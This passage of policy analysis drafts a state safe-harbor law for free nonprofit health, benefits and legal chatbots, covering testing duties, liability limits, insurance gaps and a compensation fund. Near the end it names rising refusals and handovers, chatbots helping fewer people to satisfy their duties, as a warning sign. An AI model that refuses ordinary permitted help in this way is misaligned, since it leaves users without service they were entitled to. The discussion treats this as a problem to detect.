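Legal form is the last criterion because lawyers can arrange it most easily. A company can set up a nonprofit in a few weeks, much faster than it can build up a year of test records. This criterion is meant to exclude deployers that can afford to pay injured people, counting their affiliates' money, and those that do risky work on a company's behalf. The OpenAI Foundation would fail, however careful its chatbot was, and the rural clinic would pass.

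The best argument for a simple charity-only rule is that a judge can apply it almost immediately. In the earlier example, where judges wrongly denied one motion to dismiss in ten, a lawsuit cost the charity an expected $76,000. If disputes over conduct caused four motions in ten to fail, the expected cost would rise to $184,000. A charity with $50,000 to spare may prefer a crude but reliable rule. Its board would also know before launch that it was protected, while a conduct test leaves some doubt until a court has ruled.

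A charity-only rule might also keep out more large companies. They have the staff to document their testing and the lobbyists to raise a size limit, but they can't easily become charities because their shareholders would have to give up the profits. Legislators who expect that kind of pressure could reasonably choose the charity-only rule if they also add the affiliate test and cap damages instead of barring claims, so that users injured by a careless charity still recover something.

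## Writing the clauses and trying them on cases

The models that a drafter can borrow from stop different legal consequences and leave different people to pay for an injury.

| Model | What it stops | Who gets protection | What it asks in return | Who pays the injured | How protection ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State rescue laws | Ordinary negligence claims | Unpaid helpers in an emergency | Good faith | Usually nobody | Gross negligence |
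| Volunteer Protection Act | Ordinary negligence claims | Volunteers, but not their organizations | A role in a nonprofit or public body, and any required license | The organization | Gross negligence or flagrant indifference |
| Emerson Act | Claims and prosecutions over donated food | Donors and nonprofits | Good faith and apparently wholesome food | Usually nobody | Gross negligence |
| Defibrillator law | Negligence claims | Users and owners of the machine | Owners notify, maintain and train | Usually nobody | Gross negligence, or a neglected duty that causes the harm |
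| Section 230 | Most claims over other people's posts | Online services of every kind | Almost nothing | Whoever wrote the post | The service helps create the content |
| EU AI Act exemptions | Regulatory duties and fines | Researchers and open-source projects | A research purpose or an open license | Whoever is liable under other laws | High-risk use, monetization or a purpose beyond research |
| FDA enforcement discretion | FDA enforcement | Makers of low-risk software | Staying within the tolerated uses | The maker, if a court finds it liable | The FDA changes its policy |
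| RISE Act (bill) | Most claims over errors when professionals use the tool | Developers | Published documents | The professional, if careless | Recklessness, or a late update that causes the harm |
| Utah HB 452 | Claims of unlawful or unprofessional practice | Suppliers of mental health chatbots | A filed safety policy | The supplier, for other claims | The supplier breaks its policy |
| Insured health centers | Malpractice suits against the center and its staff | Approved clinics | A yearly application and risk controls | The US Treasury | The approval lapses |
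| Vaccine program | Most suits against manufacturers | Vaccine manufacturers | A tax on each dose | A federal fund | The claimant rejects the award and sues |

Only the health center and vaccine programs reliably provide a funded payer, and both depend on taxes. A safe harbor for chatbots could combine such a payer with upkeep duties like those in the defibrillator law. The eight clauses below are written for a state legislature, and their numbers are illustrative.

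### The service and the claims

> Clause 1. This Act protects a registered deployer that offers an AI system, free or at no more than cost, to explain health conditions, public benefits or legal procedures, or to support people in distress. It does not cover the calculation of drug doses. A deployer cannot register if it is a public agency or if it and its affiliates together have more than $20 million in revenue or assets.

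The legislature could instead protect any service that "meets a public need", which would cover uses nobody has thought of yet. The list is better for a small charity because its board can tell before launch whether the charity qualifies, and a judge can check the register in minutes. A regulator could add services to the list by rule.

But chatbots sometimes give answers outside their subject. Suppose the diabetes charity's bot, registered for general information, tells a user how many units of insulin to take. If the safe harbor covers everything the bot says, it protects the charity even for the bot's most dangerous answers. If it covers only answers on the listed subjects, a careful charity loses protection when one question gets past a good filter. A fair compromise is to protect the charity for an off-subject answer only if it had set up a block on the excluded topic and tested it.

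> Clause 2. A registered deployer is not liable in ordinary negligence or strict product liability for what its system tells a user or fails to tell them. This protection does not cover gross negligence, fraud, posing as a licensed professional, misuse or loss of personal data, or unlawful discrimination.

Covering omissions in the safe harbor removes a reason for deployers to close the service, but it also protects a deployer whose bot ends the conversation whenever a user mentions suicide. The handover duty in the next clause limits that protection. The omissions clause should also bar plaintiffs from using a safeguard as proof that the deployer knew a particular user was in danger.

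The clause should also list examples of gross negligence, such as ignoring a known failure. The fraud exception would cover a charity that advertises its bot as "checked by doctors" when no doctor has seen it. The U.S. Senate's *RISE Act of 2025* (2025) also preserves state claims for fraud and knowing misrepresentation.

Posing as a professional is harder to define, because a model can claim to be a nurse without being told to. The exception should apply only if the deployer wrote the persona or knew about the behavior and did nothing to stop it, because a charity can't prevent every such claim. The argument for a stricter rule is that the user is deceived either way. Tennessee has prohibited AI systems from presenting themselves as licensed mental health professionals since July 2026, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026).

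The privacy exception could bankrupt a small charity after one leak, but it is still reasonable because the charity decides what it stores and ordinary cyber insurance usually covers data breaches. For discrimination, the clause should refer to existing civil rights law instead of creating a new test.

A legislature also has to decide how the safe harbor should treat claims under newer chatbot statutes. Orrick reports that an Oregon law on companion chatbots, which takes effect in January 2027, lets users sue for $1,000 per violation. Fifty violations would use up the hypothetical charity's spare $50,000. Its diabetes bot probably isn't a companion, but the volunteer's counselling tool might be. Shielding deployers from these claims would undo a very recent choice by lawmakers. A more modest option is to give registered deployers 30 days to correct a first violation that hurt nobody.

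### Duties that a small charity can meet

> Clause 3. The deployer must:
> (a) test the system on a published set of dangerous questions before launch, and file the results;
> (b) give users a way to reach a person, and a crisis line when nobody is on duty;
> (c) keep transcripts for three years;
> (d) report serious harm to the regulator within 15 days;
> (e) repeat part of the test each month, and the whole test when it learns that the model has changed.
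> A deployer that breaks a duty loses protection for any resulting harm, unless it shows that the breach made no difference.

The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2025) requires much more. A supplier needs a policy describing fifteen kinds of procedure, along with records of the training data, which a charity that rents a model rarely has. A supplier that breaks its policy loses the defense even if the breach did not contribute to the injury. Clause 3 instead requires a causal link, as the defibrillator law does, but the deployer must prove that its failure did not cause the injury, because the deployer has the records.

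A published set of test questions is cheap and lets a regulator compare services, but developers may train their models to pass it. If each charity writes its own questions, they will fit its users better, but a lazy charity will write easy ones. Suppose the state supplies 200 questions and the charity adds 50. A nurse who spends five minutes on each answer needs about 21 hours, which costs $1,250 at $60 an hour. Four full tests a year and twelve monthly checks of 20 questions would cost about $6,200. The charity's $100,000 safeguards budget already includes testing, so this cost shouldn't force the charity to close.

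Such a test is likely to catch only common faults. A dangerous error that appears in 1% of answers has a 92% chance of showing up at least once in 250 answers, while one that appears in 1 of 10,000 answers has about a 2.5% chance. Rare errors will come to light through injury reports, if at all.

**Handover.** Emergencies at night are a good reason to require a nurse around the clock, but 8,736 hours a year at $60 an hour would cost about $524,000, more than the charity's entire grant income. The charity can instead offer a crisis line at night and a call back the next day, though this is a worse service.

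**Transcripts and reports.** Transcripts let an injured user prove what the bot told her, but they also contain things that people would tell only a therapist. Users should be able to get copies of their transcripts and have the transcripts erased, after a warning that erasure destroys evidence. A charity may not file an incident report if it fears the report will be used in court. Pilots file tens of thousands of near-miss reports a year with a confidential aviation system that removes names and gives some protection from enforcement. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the think tank CSIS, recommends a similar database for AI, with mandatory reports of severe incidents. A chatbot law could keep incident reports out of court while leaving transcripts available to injured users.

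*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that an audit finding should expire automatically once its main assumptions stop being true, which can happen within days or weeks. The monthly check for changes to the model follows the same reasoning. Without it, a charity that never looked would never learn of a change and would stay protected.

> Clause 4. A vendor or developer must give a registered deployer 30 days' notice before changing the model that the deployer's system uses, or 24 hours' notice if the change corrects a danger.

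The charity could try to get this promise by contract, but a customer paying $300 a month has little power to negotiate. Vendors that update their models constantly will dislike the duty, but they could comply by letting registered deployers stay on an older version during the notice period.

### Immunity or an affirmative defense

> Clause 5. A court must dismiss a claim that Clause 2 covers. Before the court rules, the plaintiff may see only the transcript and the deployer's filed test results.

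An affirmative defense is better for plaintiffs than immunity because the deployer has to prove that it met the conditions. It also usually takes longer. Suppose a judge can rule on immunity after $40,000 in legal fees, while an affirmative defense requires a full exchange of evidence and costs $150,000. A charity that could afford only the first amount would go bankrupt even if its affirmative defense succeeded.

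With immunity, a charity could file false test results and win before anybody checked them. Giving the plaintiff the transcript and the results reduces that risk, and a false filing would count as fraud. Plaintiffs will also start calling ordinary mistakes gross negligence, so the judge should require specific facts, such as an ignored complaint, before letting that claim proceed. The clause should use the words "immune from suit" so that a charity can appeal at once if the judge denies immunity.

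Ohio's House Bill 628, which was still in committee in August 2026, goes further. According to CSIS, a system that passed a licensed verifier's review would gain a presumption against liability within the risk category reviewed. A plaintiff could defeat it only with clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct, a material lie to the verifier or concealing a risk. That would protect a grossly careless but honest deployer. CSIS supports licensed verifiers. The nonprofit Fathom developed the idea and sponsored the CSIS research.

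### The developer's liability

> Clause 6. This Act does not protect a developer or vendor. No contract may make a registered deployer cover their losses, or limit what the fund in Clause 7 can recover from them.

Standard contracts shift risk onto deployers. According to CSIS, the leading developers promise to cover business customers' losses from intellectual property disputes but not from bodily injury, where the usual liability cap of twelve months' fees applies.

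The U.S. Senate's AI LEAD Act would also ban contract terms that unreasonably limit a developer's liability. But if the developer is bankrupt or beyond the court's reach, the bill would let a court hold the deployer liable as if it were the developer. The volunteer, whose open-weight model may come from abroad, could then owe damages for a defect she had no part in creating. She could seek reimbursement from the developer, but the court would have held her liable because the developer couldn't be made to pay.

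The bill also treats a deployer as a developer if it intentionally uses a product contrary to its intended use and the misuse causes harm. A developer could sell to a diabetes charity under a contract that forbids medical use, then try to invoke this rule against the charity. A state draft should stop developers from relying on that ban when they know what the customer does.

Developers may still refuse to serve charities, but Clause 6 offers them some reassurance because it leaves them liable only for their own faults under existing law. The fund pays for harms that occur despite everyone's care.

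### Can a charity buy insurance?

Until recently, ordinary liability policies tended to cover AI injuries by default because they didn't mention AI. Coverage lawyers call this "silent AI" (Lyons, *Arising Out of AI?*, 2026). In January 2026, the organization that drafts American insurers' standard policy forms introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes three. The worst for the diabetes charity is CG 40 47, which removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI. CG 40 48 removes only personal and advertising injury, which includes defamation, so the insulin claim would still be covered. CG 35 08 removes injuries and damage from separate product liability cover.

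More than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and state regulators approved over 80% of such requests, according to CSIS. But insurers don't always use the exclusions they get approved. AIG, for example, has no current plans to apply its exclusion. In July, the executive who helped write the standard forms told Insurance Journal that he didn't know how many insurers had adopted them. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) warns insurance agents that most of their clients haven't checked their coverage.

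The insurer W.R. Berkley has a broader exclusion for "any actual or alleged use" of AI. It applies to professional liability policies and to the policies that protect directors and officers, so a charity's trustees could also lose their personal cover. United Policyholders' *Policyholders Should Negotiate to Limit AI Exclusions at Renewal* points out that courts read exclusions narrowly and may not enforce one that defeats the policy's purpose. That argument may help an organization whose claim is only remotely connected to AI, but it is weak when the chatbot's own answer caused the injury. The charity would also have to make it in a second lawsuit, against its insurer.

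When a regional council in North Carolina was preparing to launch AskAshleigh, a chatbot for older people and their caregivers, its director, Robert Hiett, asked the council's brokers and insurers whether it needed more cover. They told him that none of its policies covered AI operations. The council then received 30 days' notice of cancellation, which Hiett blames on his question (Hiett, in *AI, Risk, and the Public Sector*). He found new cover in time, after dealing with brokers who were slow or wanted too much paperwork. This is one person's account, but it gives other public bodies and charities a reason not to ask. Frenier, an executive at the broker Gallagher, recommends in *Managing AI Risk*, written for nonprofits, that they ask anyway and review their policies regularly. A legislature could make asking safer by forbidding insurers to cancel a policy because the customer asked about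 AI.

Specialist insurers have begun to fill the gap:

- Testudo covers bodily injury from AI answers. It won't insure developers or vendors that customize a foundation model to create a specific application, according to Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. A charity that adds its own instructions and leaflets would want a written assurance that this doesn't describe it.
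- HSB announced cover for small businesses in March 2026 that includes bodily injury. It sells only through partner insurers and needed regulators' approval first, according to Coverager's *HSB introduces AI liability insurance for small businesses*.
- AXA XL offers an AI addition to its cyber policy, but CSIS reports that it excludes companies that merely use somebody else's model.

Specialist policies offer limits of up to $25 million or $50 million, far more than a charity with one $200,000 injury a year needs. A small charity's problem is getting a policy and paying for it. Prices are hard to compare because insurers assess each client separately. Testudo's chief executive told Ross (2026) that the company can quote within an hour, so a drafter could quickly test the assumed $150,000 bill for insurance and legal defense by asking 20 charities to request quotes.

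The shortage may be temporary. CSIS cites the law professors Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, who think fears about insuring AI will prove exaggerated because existing policies are already paying some claims. If they are right, the legislature could later replace the fund with compulsory insurance. Requiring insurance now would exclude charities that can't find any.

### Paying for the injuries

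> Clause 7. A fund pays users injured by a registered system, without requiring proof of carelessness. It may recover the money from a vendor or developer at fault, or from a deployer that broke its duties. If the fund cannot pay claims in full, Clause 2 does not apply to later conversations.

The careful charity still injures one person each year, and compensating that person costs $200,000, or $2 a conversation. The charity has $50,000 to spare, so it can contribute 50 cents a conversation, and someone else has to pay the other $150,000.

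**Government** could pay the cost from general taxes. The cost is more than the federal program's maximum of about $86,000 per health center, even though the service is much smaller. In the example, though, keeping the careful charity open is worth at least $450,000 a year more than letting it close. The main risk is that a later budget cut would leave deployers protected and users unpaid. The last sentence of Clause 7 prevents that, but it could also expose a careful charity to lawsuits because of a state budget dispute.

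**Developers** could pay through higher prices or direct contributions. A developer that receives $3,600 a year from the charity won't volunteer $150,000.

**A levy on commercial chatbots** would have to collect one cent from each of 15 million conversations. A company would barely notice the amount, but its customers would be paying for injuries that another service caused. A levy on revenue would be easier to collect, since companies already track their revenue. It could also exempt small startups.

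The same charity would need only $100,000 more in grants to pay for insurance and legal defense and stay open under ordinary negligence law, without a safe harbor. The fund costs $50,000 more than that, and the extra money compensates people the charity injures despite taking reasonable care, who get nothing today. Legislators who don't think the public owes those people anything should prefer the grant, if an insurer will cover the charity.

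The charity also can't put its whole $50,000 into the fund if it has other costs. If filing and reporting cost $10,000, its contribution would fall to 40 cents a conversation and the gap would rise to $160,000.

Pooling is essential because a charity that averages one harm a year would cause two or more in about a quarter of years. Twenty careful charities would cause about 20 harms a year, costing $4 million, of which they could pay $1 million. If the harms were independent, a reserve of $6 million would be enough in all but about one year in 75. But if all 20 charities used the same chatbot to save on audits, one bad update could injure users of every service at once. The fund would need its own insurance against that, or a rule that registered services can't all depend on one model.

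### The end date and the data

> Clause 8. This Act expires after five years. Its protection and the fund's duty to pay continue for conversations that took place before then. Every year, each deployer must report its number of conversations, handovers, complaints and serious harms.

Foundations that fund three-year projects and charities hiring staff would prefer a permanent law. But permanent protection is hard to withdraw once organizations depend on it, and nobody yet knows how often these services hurt people. Connecticut's *Public Act No. 26-100* (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026) sets an end date of March 31, 2031, for a related pilot in which private bodies will check AI models against safety standards. Applicants must define the level of risk they consider acceptable and propose ways to measure it, with targets and data sources. The state may approve up to five bodies, and outside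 researchers must evaluate the results, according to a bill analysis (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026).

Annual reports alone wouldn't show whether the safe harbor worked, because careful charities might have opened services anyway. If more charities apply than the fund can cover, the state could choose by lottery and follow both groups. It should also read a random sample of transcripts from each service, since charities can't report injuries they miss.

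### Four cases

**A vendor changes the model.** The diabetes charity passed its tests in March. In April, its vendor switches to a new model without notice. A week later, the bot tells a user that her vomiting and rapid breathing, which are warning signs of a dangerous complication of diabetes, can wait until Monday. She ends up in intensive care with $200,000 in losses.

The charity is protected because it couldn't have known and its next monthly check wasn't yet due. The fund pays the user and then claims the money from the vendor, which broke Clause 4 and can't rely on its contractual cap of $3,600. The vendor may have insurance for this, since Big I notes that technology companies usually buy policies covering errors in their products. If the vendor is bankrupt, the fund bears the loss.

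If the vendor did give notice and the charity ignored it, or if nobody at the charity had run the monthly checks, the charity loses protection unless it can show that testing wouldn't have revealed the fault. The fund still pays the user and recovers what it can from the charity, so the user doesn't have to collect from an organization with little money. Either version would have settled the dispute over Tessa faster than NEDA and its vendor did.

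**A hobbyist abandons a counselling tool.** The hobbyist registers in January, stops reading her messages in June and leaves the tool running. In September, after three users have complained about dismissive answers, it responds dismissively to a suicidal user, who is seriously injured.

She isn't protected, because she ignored complaints about a known failure. The fund pays the user, since her registration was still valid, and can recover at most the $20,000 she owns from her. If the same thing happens after her registration lapses in January, the fund owes nothing. The user can then sue only her, and perhaps the model's developer if the model itself was defective, so he will probably recover very little.

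Software can fix that more easily than money can. The regulator could require every registered tool run by an individual to shut down automatically unless its owner logs in every 30 days. The tool should first warn regular users and then show a crisis line in place of the chat, because some people will have come to rely on it.

A foundation with $3 billion sets up a nonprofit subsidiary with twelve staff and no income to offer free health advice. A user follows a careless answer and loses $200,000.

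The safe harbor doesn't protect the subsidiary, because Clause 1 counts its parent's assets. The user can sue the subsidiary for ordinary negligence but may not be able to collect, since a parent generally doesn't owe its subsidiary's debts. The draft therefore needs another sentence requiring any affiliate whose wealth disqualifies a deployer to guarantee judgments against that deployer or buy insurance that covers them. The cost shouldn't drive the foundation away. At the careful charity's rate of harm, five million conversations a year would injure 50 people, and compensating all of them would cost $10 million, or about 0.3% of the foundation's assets. The foundation may still close the free tier to protect its reputation, in which case some users would lose a good service.

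**A city chatbot gives wrong legal advice.** The chatbot tells a resident that she has 90 days to appeal a refusal of food benefits, when the limit is 60. She appeals on day 75, the city rejects her appeal as late, and she loses $300 a month in benefits for eight months.

The draft doesn't protect the city, because public agencies can't register, but it doesn't make the city liable either. If state law keeps the city immune, she can't collect from it. Suing the vendor would be difficult, since negligence law mainly protects against physical harm and a lawyer would cost more than the $2,400 she lost, so she would bear the loss herself. An airline passenger can recover money for a similar error. CSIS lists a loss of 812 Canadian dollars for Air Canada over false information from its chatbot.

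The best remedy is to let the resident appeal late. A legislature could require agencies to accept any appeal filed by the date their own chatbot gave, if the resident has the transcript. This would cost the city only the benefits it should have paid. The same rule should apply if a registered charity runs the bot for the city, because the fund covers injuries but not income lost through missed deadlines.

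### Signs that the safe harbor is failing

A regulator that collects the Clause 8 reports could notice trouble well before the five years end.

- **Claims with no payer.** Injured users win awards that the fund, the vendor and the deployer all fail to pay. The state should stop registering new services until the fund has enough money.
- **No incident reports.** One careful charity has about a 37% chance of a year without serious harm and a 5% chance of three such years in a row. Twenty charities that report nothing in a year are almost certainly missing injuries or hiding them.
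- **Firms moving risky work into charities.** A new nonprofit gets most of its money from one company, employs the company's former staff or sends it the transcripts. The regulator should ask whether the company had planned to run the service itself.
- **No new services.** Registrations come only from charities that already ran chatbots, and closures continue at the old rate. Liability was probably not what kept the others away.
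- **Legal bills that don't fall.** Plaintiffs allege gross negligence in nearly every case and judges let most of the claims continue. The definition needs clearer examples.
- **Emptier answers.** Handovers and refusals rise while complaints about dangerous advice stay level. Deployers may be meeting their duties by helping fewer people.
- **Developers leaving.** Vendors drop registered charities or raise their prices after Clause 6 takes effect. The legislature may then have to limit what the fund can recover from developers that offer free or discounted access.
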